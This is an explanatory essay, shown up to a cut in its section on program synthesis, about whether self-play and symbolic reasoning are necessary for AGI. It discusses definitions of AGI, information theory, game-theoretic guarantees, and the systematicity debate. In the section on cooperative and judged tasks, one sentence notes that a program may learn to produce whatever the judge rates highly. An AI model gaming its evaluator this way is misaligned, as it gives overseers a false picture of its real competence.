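# Whether self-play and symbolic reasoning are necessary for artificial general intelligence

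## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth of human ability. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of text and then improve by trial and error. Some researchers think this method lacks something AGI requires. One candidate is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did at chess and Go. Another is symbolic reasoning, which applies fixed rules to explicit expressions such as equations or code. Other researchers expect larger networks, with some search over possible answers, to be enough.

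Much of this disagreement is about definitions. "Self-play", "AGI" and "necessary" each have more than one meaning in the literature, and a result that settles the question under one meaning can leave it open under another.

### Networks, learning and search

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for words, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs other numbers. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units influence each other, and big models have hundreds of billions of them. To train a network, engineers run an example through it, measure how wrong the output is, adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. This approach was out of favor for a while. According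 to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, by 1971 most of the field preferred to code rules by hand, and researchers in that decade turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then statements.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

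Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of the worked examples used in ordinary training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. For a language model, the environment can be a set of mathematics problems, with a reward for each answer that a program marks correct. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Transformer* credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

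An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action in each state. A policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. A value network estimates the outcome from a given state, such as the chance of winning from a chess position.

Tree search uses both networks. The program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on, forming a tree of possibilities. In any interesting game, the full tree is far too large to explore, so the policy network selects the branches to follow and the value network evaluates the positions where the search stops. The general idea is much older than these networks. Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI research, described a problem solver that generates possible solutions one after another until one passes a test. They argued that, with limited computing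 resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

### Self-play, strict and broad

Zhang and colleagues use "self-play" in the strict sense, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. In noughts and crosses, for example, a program plays both sides, at first at random. When crosses wins, training makes the winning side's moves a little more probable and the losing side's a little less. The improved program then plays both sides of the next game, so its opponent has improved too. No human has to supply any games, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Past versions are useful because in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, strategies beat each other in a cycle. A learner that only faces its latest self can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back without getting better overall.

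In the broad sense, self-play covers any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into three roles: a proposer sets a task, a solver attempts it and a verifier checks the attempt. One language model can fill all three roles, or a computer can do the checking. For example, the model writes a five-line program, picks an input and predicts the output. The computer then runs the program, and training rewards a correct prediction.

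Liu and colleagues themselves put this process under the heading "Not Real Self-Play" and compare it to a curriculum that the learner writes for itself. One role's gain need not be the other's loss, and the theory of competitive games, with its equilibrium in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, does not carry over. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search outside games, found no accepted standard definition of self-play, and many authors who claimed to use it although no version of their system competed with any other. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) also distinguishes self-play from retraining a model on its own outputs, which involves no second player.

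The strict claim is much easier to refute than the broad one. A general system that had never faced an opponent would be a counterexample to the strict claim, but not to the broad claim if it had invented its own exercises. Reinforcement learning on problems that people wrote is not self-play in either sense.

### Symbolic reasoning and program synthesis

Symbolic reasoning means manipulating explicit, discrete expressions by rules that apply regardless of content. For example, subtracting 3 from both sides of x + 3 = 7 gives x = 4, and the same method works on a new equation with forty-digit numbers. A system that had only memorized many solved equations might do well on familiar ones but fail on the new one, which is why researchers test with unfamiliar content.

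Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits a specification or a set of examples. Suppose the examples are 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 10 → 21. The candidate "add 3" fits the first example but not the second. "Double it and add 1" fits all three, and it can then be run on a new input, such as 50, to get 101. The part that proposes candidates need not be symbolic. A language model can suggest programs while an ordinary computer runs them against the examples, and this combination is called a neurosymbolic system.

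### Two definitions of AGI

Many definitions of AGI are based on performance across human tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% in total and zero on storing new long-term memories. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. It evaluates what a system accomplishes and deliberately leaves open how.

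The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, defines it more fully as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a known task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored and returns the stored action. Given unlimited data, such a table can master any video game, but it hardly generalises at all.

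The table also shows how the definition can change the answer. A table with enough good entries would qualify if only performance matters, even though it contains neither self-play nor symbolic reasoning, but it would fail if learning efficiency matters. The definition also affects how we judge self-play. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Under a performance definition, that practice matters only as a training expense, while under Chollet's definition it counts against the system. A model might instead practise for ages on other things and then pick up a new game in minutes. Chollet's measure takes account of prior knowledge as well as experience, so the earlier practice would still count against the model, though people can reasonably disagree about how much.

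Hendrycks and colleagues include deduction and algebra among their tests for AGI, so a system that cannot do them falls short of AGI by their definition. This makes symbolic reasoning necessary as an ability. The dispute, however, is about whether the mechanism inside the system must be symbolic, and the definition leaves that open.

People already disagree in this way about whether AGI has arrived. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The models that he and Peter Norvig had in mind in 2023 had learned mainly by predicting text. If those models were AGI, strict self-play is unnecessary and the question was settled years ago. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser quotes, replies that a truly intelligent system should not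 need to take in the whole internet. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition and that no generally accepted test exists.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess this claim under several families of definition. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It failed under definitions based on psychological testing and on skill acquisition, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing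 workers. One author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact results deserve some caution, but it is hard to dispute that they differ by definition.

### What "necessary" can mean

"AGI needs symbolic reasoning" can express several quite different claims:

- No possible system could do without it. On a performance definition the lookup table refutes this, at least on paper. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Nobody could build a table with an entry for each, since the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. But such a table is logically possible.
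- No affordable system could do without it. This is the version that matters to someone deciding what to build, and its truth can change as computing gets cheaper.
- Designers must build it in. A network that picked up algebra from textbooks would be a counterexample.
- It must arise somewhere in the system, even if training produces it. The same network would now count as support.
- The system needs it during training, or needs it while running. Self-play is a way of training, so the question is mostly about symbols. A proof checker might mark a model's answers in training and then disappear, or the model might call on it in everyday use.

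The running-time version of the claim depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it (its harness), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Under their rule, a language model with a built-in code interpreter has a symbolic part.

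The most famous necessity claim in AI is Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system that builds and transforms structures of symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Interaction and resistance* (2016) reproduces the passage in which they explain that "necessary" means any generally intelligent system would "prove upon analysis" to be a physical symbol system. They did not require that anyone had designed it as one, so a trained network could support the hypothesis. Testing this would require examining the network's internal workings.

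They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if large enough, could be organised further to show general intelligence. Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. Self-play might be one of several ways to reach AGI, which would make it sufficient but unnecessary, or every way might require it along with other things, which would make it necessary but insufficient. Calling an ingredient useful is a much weaker claim than either. It means only that systems do better with it, or reach AGI sooner or with fewer resources.

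### How to read the evidence

A single general system that lacks the ingredient would refute the strong claim, however many other systems have used it. But people dispute whether a given system is general, for the reasons above, and whether it really lacks the ingredient. For example, a language model may have no symbolic component that anyone designed, but it could have learned one from the many proofs and computer programs in its training text.

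Ablations are the most common experiments in this field. Researchers remove one component, such as search, and measure how much worse the system gets. For game programs they usually report the loss in Elo points, a scale of playing strength. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91. So a program that loses 400 points when researchers switch off its search can expect about 9 points from 100 games against its intact self.

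If a game-playing program becomes much weaker without search, that shows search is very useful to that program, in that game, with that amount of computing. It does not show that search is necessary, since a larger network or longer training might make up the loss. If removing a component does not weaken the program, that result is equally limited to the setup tested, because another component may have compensated for its absence. Comparing the weakened program with an outside standard is often more informative. If it still beats every human champion, the missing component was not necessary for superhuman play at that game, however much it improved the program.

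Repeated failure without the ingredient supports necessity only weakly, since the failures may reflect too little computing or too few attempts. The symbol hypothesis, which *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) describes as an empirical generalisation, relied partly on this kind of evidence. The case for necessity was that humans appeared to be symbol systems and that no alternative approach had done nearly as well. Newell listed neural networks among the alternatives that symbolic AI had far outstripped, but today's large language models are all neural networks.

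The argument from humans is also limited because it rests on a single example. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes that a property should count as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not just because humans happen to have it. That is the right standard, but studying more humans cannot show that a property meets it. Humans are better evidence against a necessity claim than for one. People become generally intelligent without playing millions of games against copies of themselves, so strict self-play within a single lifetime cannot be a requirement. A defender can answer that competition among our ancestors over many generations served the same purpose, but this stretches "self-play" well beyond its strict sense.

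## Why self-play might be necessary

The case for self-play begins with the limits of learning from people. In its strongest form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human data is finite, and a system that only imitates people cannot get far beyond human skill.
2. To go further, a system must learn from experience that it produces itself.
3. An equally matched opponent supplies that experience, with tasks of the right difficulty at every level of skill and without end, and nothing else does.
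4. Therefore, no system can become generally intelligent without self-play.

Few researchers have defended all four lines. Without the words "nothing else does", the argument supports only the claim that self-play is useful, not that it is necessary, and the best-known advocates of self-play mostly left those words out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to calling self-play necessary in June 2017. In an email to Elon Musk and others, now in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he called it "a key path to AGI", which leaves room for other paths. However capable the agents in a competitive environment are, he wrote, they face "the exact level of challenge", because each can win only by outsmarting others of similar ability. He argued that children challenge each other, and that a group of superintelligences would too. He concluded that such agents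 would have to become more intelligent "without bound". A month later he predicted that, once computers were fast enough, researchers would find the right algorithm for AGI within two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

### What human data can teach

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) expect AI developers to run out soon of high-quality human data that can still improve a strong model. They also point out that human text doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) had made a similar point in *Reward is enough*, where they argued that a system learning from a fixed set of recordings would mostly solve problems that the recordings already solve. For example, plenty of data on squirrels collecting nuts is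 unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, but they expect it to fall short of superhuman intelligence. If AGI means human breadth, that limit does not rule out reaching it with human data. However, human ability includes making discoveries, so a machine that matches people must sometimes be able to add to what people know. Physicists went on to develop relativity after 1900, but a perfect imitation of everything they wrote before then would not contain it.

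Human skill probably doesn't limit what a model can learn from human data either, because predicting a text can require more skill than writing it. In Sutskever's example, a mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) tested a simplified version of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of how likely each symbol was to follow each other one. A language model was then trained on the sequences along with the table, but with part of the table missing. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. It learned to do this, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. This is a toy example, but it shows a model acquiring a skill that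 its source lacked.

### Whether computation can create information

Suppose that a system does need experience of its own making. An old objection is that it cannot get anything out of such experience that it did not already have. The mathematics behind this is the data processing inequality. Let W be the thing we want to know about, X the data we have collected, and Y anything we compute from X. Then

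I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If a photograph shows only the front of a house, no editing can reveal what the back looks like.

A similar result holds when the information in a file is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can turn a small file into a huge one, but the huge file still has a short description, because the small file and the program together describe it. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a training procedure, both easy to describe. By this measure, its trained network holds hardly more information than those short descriptions, even though it takes up megabytes. The theorems therefore seem to contradict Sutskever's claim that self-play gets "something out of nothing".

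Finzi and colleagues reply that the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer, on hearing the rules of chess, could work out the best move in every position, so a trained network would be no news to it. For everyone else, knowing the rules is very different from knowing how to win. Their own measure of information, which they call epiplexity, allows for this. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

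|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict in the data X. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn from it. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. Unlike the classical quantities, both can rise substantially when a computer processes data.

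Their clearest demonstration uses a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite state to its left neighbour, so the pattern slides along the row. The model learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Rule 30 scrambled the rows so thoroughly that the model made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide in regular ways, and the model kept improving slowly as training went on.

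So a closed system can learn by computing, which answers the objection in its general form. But computation alone doesn't guarantee useful learning. Rule 30 takes as much computation to run as rule 54, yet the model learned nothing from it, and Finzi and colleagues warn that a model trained on data with high epiplexity may still learn structures that are irrelevant to a given task. Computation also can't supply facts that don't follow from what the system starts with. A program that plays itself at chess can work out the consequences of the rules, but it can't work out the melting point of tungsten.

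Sutton's later objection to synthetic (computer-generated) training data concerns this gap. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. This is a serious objection to self-play in a simulator if the aim is competence in the world, but it doesn't apply to chess, because the rules describe the game completely.

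### Opponents as a source of tasks

Self-play might be necessary because a player without an opponent can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones get in the way, produces the game that has occupied people for millennia.

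When an agent trains without opponents, researchers have to keep designing new environments by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Opponents create new problems for each other. Whenever one player finds a better strategy, the other's old strategy stops working, and its search for a new one changes the problem for the first player again. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. In self-play, the opponent is also well matched to the learner, and exploits the learner's mistakes until the learner corrects them.

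Self-play can run out of new challenges, though. In noughts and crosses, both copies soon learn to force a draw, and the curriculum stops there. Sutskever's "without bound" cannot be literally true of any finite game, although in chess or Go the limit may be too far off to matter.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) offers a more exact test. It calls a system open-ended, for a given observer, if its output stays both novel and learnable. Output is novel if, however much the observer has learned, something harder to predict will always come later. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier output makes the later output easier to predict. A television showing random static is not novel, because an observer who has recognised the static has nothing else to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not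 learnable. AlphaGo met both conditions for human experts, who learned from its games while it kept finding new strategies that beat them as its training continued.

Yet Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo's kind of self-play too narrow to discover new science or technology by itself, because such discoveries can require insights from quite separate fields. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not".

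A bigger problem for the claim of necessity is that well-judged tasks can be generated without an opponent. DeepMind's AdA agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, while an automatic procedure kept picking the ones it stood to learn most from. Another system, POET, makes small changes to the terrain its agents must cross and looks for versions that challenge them. Neither method needs an opponent of equal strength. Both have limits, since AdA's progress began to level off after about a month and POET will stop once its agents can handle every possible terrain. But self-play has the same kind of limit, because an opponent can only pose problems that the rules of the game allow.

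Hughes and colleagues claim that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, which is different from claiming that self-play is necessary for general intelligence. Their claim is about what is practical. They concede that some fixed dataset could teach a model everything it needed, but think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

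Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, a narrow class of games in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Silver and colleagues note that in these games, a Nash equilibrium strategy achieves the best possible result against a worst-case opponent. At equilibrium, your opponent cannot gain by switching strategies, so no switch can make you do worse. A program that reaches equilibrium by playing only itself will therefore do at least as well against any new opponent as it does against itself.

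A learner that trains only to beat its latest version can get stuck in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose instead that each new version finds the best reply to the whole history of moves so far, counting a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is paper again, which scores +1 against the history, while scissors scores 0 and rock −1. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie at +1. If the learner changes its move whenever two moves tie for best, it then plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The best reply keeps cycling, but the share of each move approaches one third. After 303 rounds, the learner has played rock 100 times, paper 101 times and scissors 102 times.

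Playing each move a third of the time, at random, is the equilibrium strategy. Any reply to it has an expected score of

(1/3)(+1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) = 0

so no opponent can gain an advantage. A player who chose rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each would be open to exploitation, because an opponent who always played paper would earn (1/2)(+1) + (1/4)(0) + (1/4)(−1) = 1/4 per game. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under this procedure approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The guarantee applies to the average, so a designer who keeps only the latest version may lose it. Successful self-play programs, Leibo and colleagues report, generally train against a large and varied collection of their old versions.

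The guarantee provides only safety. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every game.

The proof does not hold outside this class of games. With three players, two can combine against the third even if the total score is fixed, so an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. The averages can also cycle forever, as in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Lloyd Shapley described in 1964, in which a tie scores as badly as a loss.

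Cooperation poses a different problem for self-play, because a cooperative task can have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. A program that has practised only with copies of itself may learn to drive on the left and then meet people who drive on the right. Some equilibria are also worse than others for everyone, so reaching one doesn't show that the program has played well. Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving a medical opinion, have no rule that determines a winner. A person or another model then has to judge, and the program may simply learn to produce what the judge rates highly.

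### Experience without an opponent

Sutskever has since moved away from his view of 2017. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that self-play had interested him because it could create models using only computing power, without data. But he now considered its old form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow", though good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. He thought self-play was now used in related forms, such as debates between models, or training one model to find mistakes in another's work. He also saw some value in competition as a source of variety, since an agent has a reason to try a different approach when its rivals are all trying the same one.

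Silver and Sutton also no longer require an opponent. Their essay lists the victories of self-play in board games and video games, then observes that these agents never progressed from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. They want agents to learn by acting in that world, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam grades or the strength of a new material. They still think the challenge must grow with the learner, because an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checked its proofs but did not compete with it.

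In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues conjectured that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could become generally intelligent. The environment might include other agents, but they did not have to be copies of the learner, so the conjecture does not require self-play. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute that reward suffices. At his company, Ineffable Intelligence, Silver is now pursuing a version of the idea that uses no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

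These researchers still share the belief that a system must learn from its own experience. That position is much weaker than the one in the numbered argument, and reinforcement learning on human-written problems satisfies it.

### Whether people are a counterexample

People are a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires self-play, since they learn mostly from one another. Children do not have to rediscover arithmetic, because they learn it from parents, teachers and books. As Sutskever pointed out in his email, friends of the same age make well-matched opponents, but children do not learn to read by competing with them.

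According to the online essay *An observation on self-play*, Sutskever gave the evolutionary reply in a 2017 talk, arguing that our ancestors had already done the competing. Once early humans lived in complex groups, the main threat to each person was "less the lion and more the other humans". Natural selection then favoured anyone slightly cleverer than the rest, which raised the standard for everyone else. Leibo and colleagues cite a 1976 version of this idea by Nicholas Humphrey. On his theory, living among clever companions made it worthwhile to be cleverer still, until anatomy prevented brains from growing.

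Leibo and colleagues see a gap in this explanation. Autocurricula exist throughout animal evolution, yet other apes did not accumulate innovations as humans did. They suggest that the difference is our exceptionally long cultural memory, which preserves old innovations and so keeps rivals from cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also suggest that cooperation contributed. Groups that punished aggressive members may have become more tolerant over generations, which created opportunities for better communication and ultimately for language.

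If they are right, human intelligence owes much to knowledge inherited from others, and a language model gets much of that knowledge from its training text. Competition may have been necessary to produce the first general intelligence but not a later one that can learn from its writing. Evolution might still have given people something that no book contains. Sutskever remarked to Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply. He thought evolution might have given people an advantage over models trained on text, such as the emotions that guide our decisions. A machine might then need some substitute for those emotions, but it would not have to get it by competing.

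## Why symbolic reasoning might be necessary

Most arguments for symbolic reasoning start from the requirement that a general intelligence handle situations it wasn't prepared for. According to these arguments, a system can do this reliably, or efficiently, only by breaking a situation into parts and reasoning about them symbolically. A neural network that learns from examples might instead learn patterns that hold only in situations similar to those examples.

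### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

The hypothesis that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system depends heavily on what counts as one. Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* describes a machine that combines physical patterns (symbols) into expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a computer can use a file's name to open or delete the file. Some expressions designate processes that the machine can carry out, as a computer runs a stored program.

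Newell and Simon knew of no purely logical proof of the hypothesis. Their evidence that symbols suffice came from twenty years of programs for puzzles, chess, scheduling and language. Their evidence that symbols are necessary came mainly from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote symbolic programs to model what they did. This is decent evidence about thinking that people can put into words, but much weaker evidence about abilities such as recognising a face. Newell and Simon themselves suspected that special parallel machinery in the eye and ear partly explains people's superiority in perception.

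Their definition also fits almost any general-purpose computer, including those that run large language models. If running on such a computer were enough, the hypothesis would be true of today's AI but uninteresting. Weather simulations run on the same computers, and that doesn't show that storms are made of symbols. The interesting version of the hypothesis is that the system's thoughts must be symbolic expressions, whatever hardware they run on. The best-known argument for this version came twelve years later.

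### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), start from the fact that anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but no native speaker is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and find it in thought as well as language. They expect it in animals too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse.

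Their explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that has the parts and the rule for combining them can think both. Inference works similarly. The same operation, detaching one part, lets you conclude P from "P and Q and R" and from "P and Q". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a thought was a node with no internal structure, and reasoning consisted of nodes activating each other. Such a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", because each inference needs its own connection. People don't have gaps like this, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind.

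The argument shows that nothing in the design of such a network prevents gaps, but training might. The same names appear often in English text as both subjects and objects, so a network that learns from it should learn to treat them alike in both roles. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same objection to current systems, arguing that systematicity does not follow from their architecture and that the techniques meant to supply it are ad hoc additions. This matters if the aim is to explain why human minds are systematic. A machine only has to be systematic, whether through its architecture or its training, although an architectural guarantee would be useful where rare failures are serious.

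Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a network can implement a symbolic system. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for their opponents. Networks either cannot explain systematic thought, and so fail as a theory of the mind, or explain it by implementing a language of thought, and so are no alternative to symbols. For someone building a machine, this is a large concession, because it allows a plain network to become generally intelligent as long as it ends up working symbolically inside.

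A system can have a rule and still sometimes fail to apply it. Few people can follow a sentence with nested clauses such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory and attention, since people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses. A defender of networks can likewise argue that a language model that gets short sums right and very long ones wrong has the rule for addition but is limited in how far it can apply it.

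### Variables and what training finds

*A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers the long debate over a 1999 study by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his colleagues. Seven-month-old infants heard strings of syllables that followed a pattern such as ABA, as in "ga ti ga". They then heard unfamiliar syllables, arranged either in the same pattern or in a different one such as ABB, and could tell the two patterns apart. Marcus's group could not reproduce this result with neural networks, and attributed the failure to the networks' lack of symbolic operations. They argued that the infants had learned a rule with variables, in which any syllable can fill the first position and the third must match it.

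Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) uses a simpler example, in which a small network has to copy binary numbers. During training it sees only even numbers, which end in 0. When it receives 1111, it tends to answer 1110, while most people who had seen the same examples would answer 1111. The error comes from the training procedure, which adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so its connections never change, while training keeps pushing the last output unit towards 0.

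A network of the same size could copy every number perfectly if it had the right connections. Networks can represent any rule that a digital circuit can. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by −1 and switches on if the total is above −1.5. When both inputs are on, the total is −2 and the unit stays off, but in every other case it switches on. This is the logical operation NAND, and engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn and their opponents agreed about this, but they could not settle by argument whether training on realistic examples would find such connections. In 2019 Alhama and Zuidema reported that many rival models had followed Marcus's study and that the debate was still open.

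*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) made progress by changing the training. The network was trained on many small language puzzles in which the meanings of made-up words kept changing. A puzzle might show that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then ask for "lug fep". The network couldn't rely on memorised meanings, so it had to learn to work out what each part meant and recombine the parts. It became about as systematic as people who took the same tests. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes networks that, after similar training, could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from their study examples. Like people, they did better when the examples were grouped by kind than when the kinds were mixed.

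Lake and Baroni's result refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols cannot generalise systematically, but it is less clear how far the result extends. The puzzles were small, and the researchers designed all the training tasks to exercise this one skill. The network also remained poor at kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing outputs longer than any in its training.

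In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning accept that symbols play a role in intelligence but argue that people and machines can learn to manipulate them from experience, without having the ability built in. If they are right, AGI could need symbolic reasoning even if its developers don't have to program it in.

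### Searching for programs

Chollet's case for symbols follows from his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and his 2019 paper proposed program synthesis as a research direction. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) gives the fuller argument, which distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first is judging how similar things are on a continuous scale, as when you recognise a friend from an unfamiliar angle. The second is finding exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job on different data and replaces them with one general function. Knoop and Chollet think neural networks are good at judging similarity but poorly suited to finding exact structure, and that human thought needs both.

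To meet a new problem, on this view, a machine should assemble a new program from basic operations. A few examples can be enough to learn from, because most wrong programs will fail on at least one of them. The difficulty is the number of programs. Suppose there are 40 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and a program is a sequence of them. The number of possible programs is

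40^5 = 102,400,000 for 5 steps

40^10 ≈ 10^16 for 10 steps

A computer that tests a million programs a second would finish the five-step programs in under two minutes but would need more than 300 years for the ten-step ones. If a neural network first uses the problem to narrow each step to 4 candidates, only 4^10, or about a million, ten-step programs remain, which the computer can test in about a second.

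Newell and Simon observed that the chess programs of their day sometimes explored a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because a master recognises about 50,000 patterns that suggest what to try. Knoop and Chollet also use chess as their model, in which intuition proposes a few moves and step-by-step calculation checks them.

The guiding network may discard an operation that the solution needs. If the right operation is among its four candidates 90% of the time, independently at each step, the probability of keeping the solution through all ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. The method therefore needs a very accurate network, and a sceptic can ask why such a network should not just write out the answer. The best reply is that a computer can run each candidate program on the examples and reject those that fail, a check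 it cannot make on an answer given without a program.

Another way to reduce the search is to make the programs shorter. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that does this by growing its own library of operations, in a cycle of waking and sleeping:

- While awake, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks.
- In one sleep phase, it turns useful pieces of those programs into new operations and adds them to the library.
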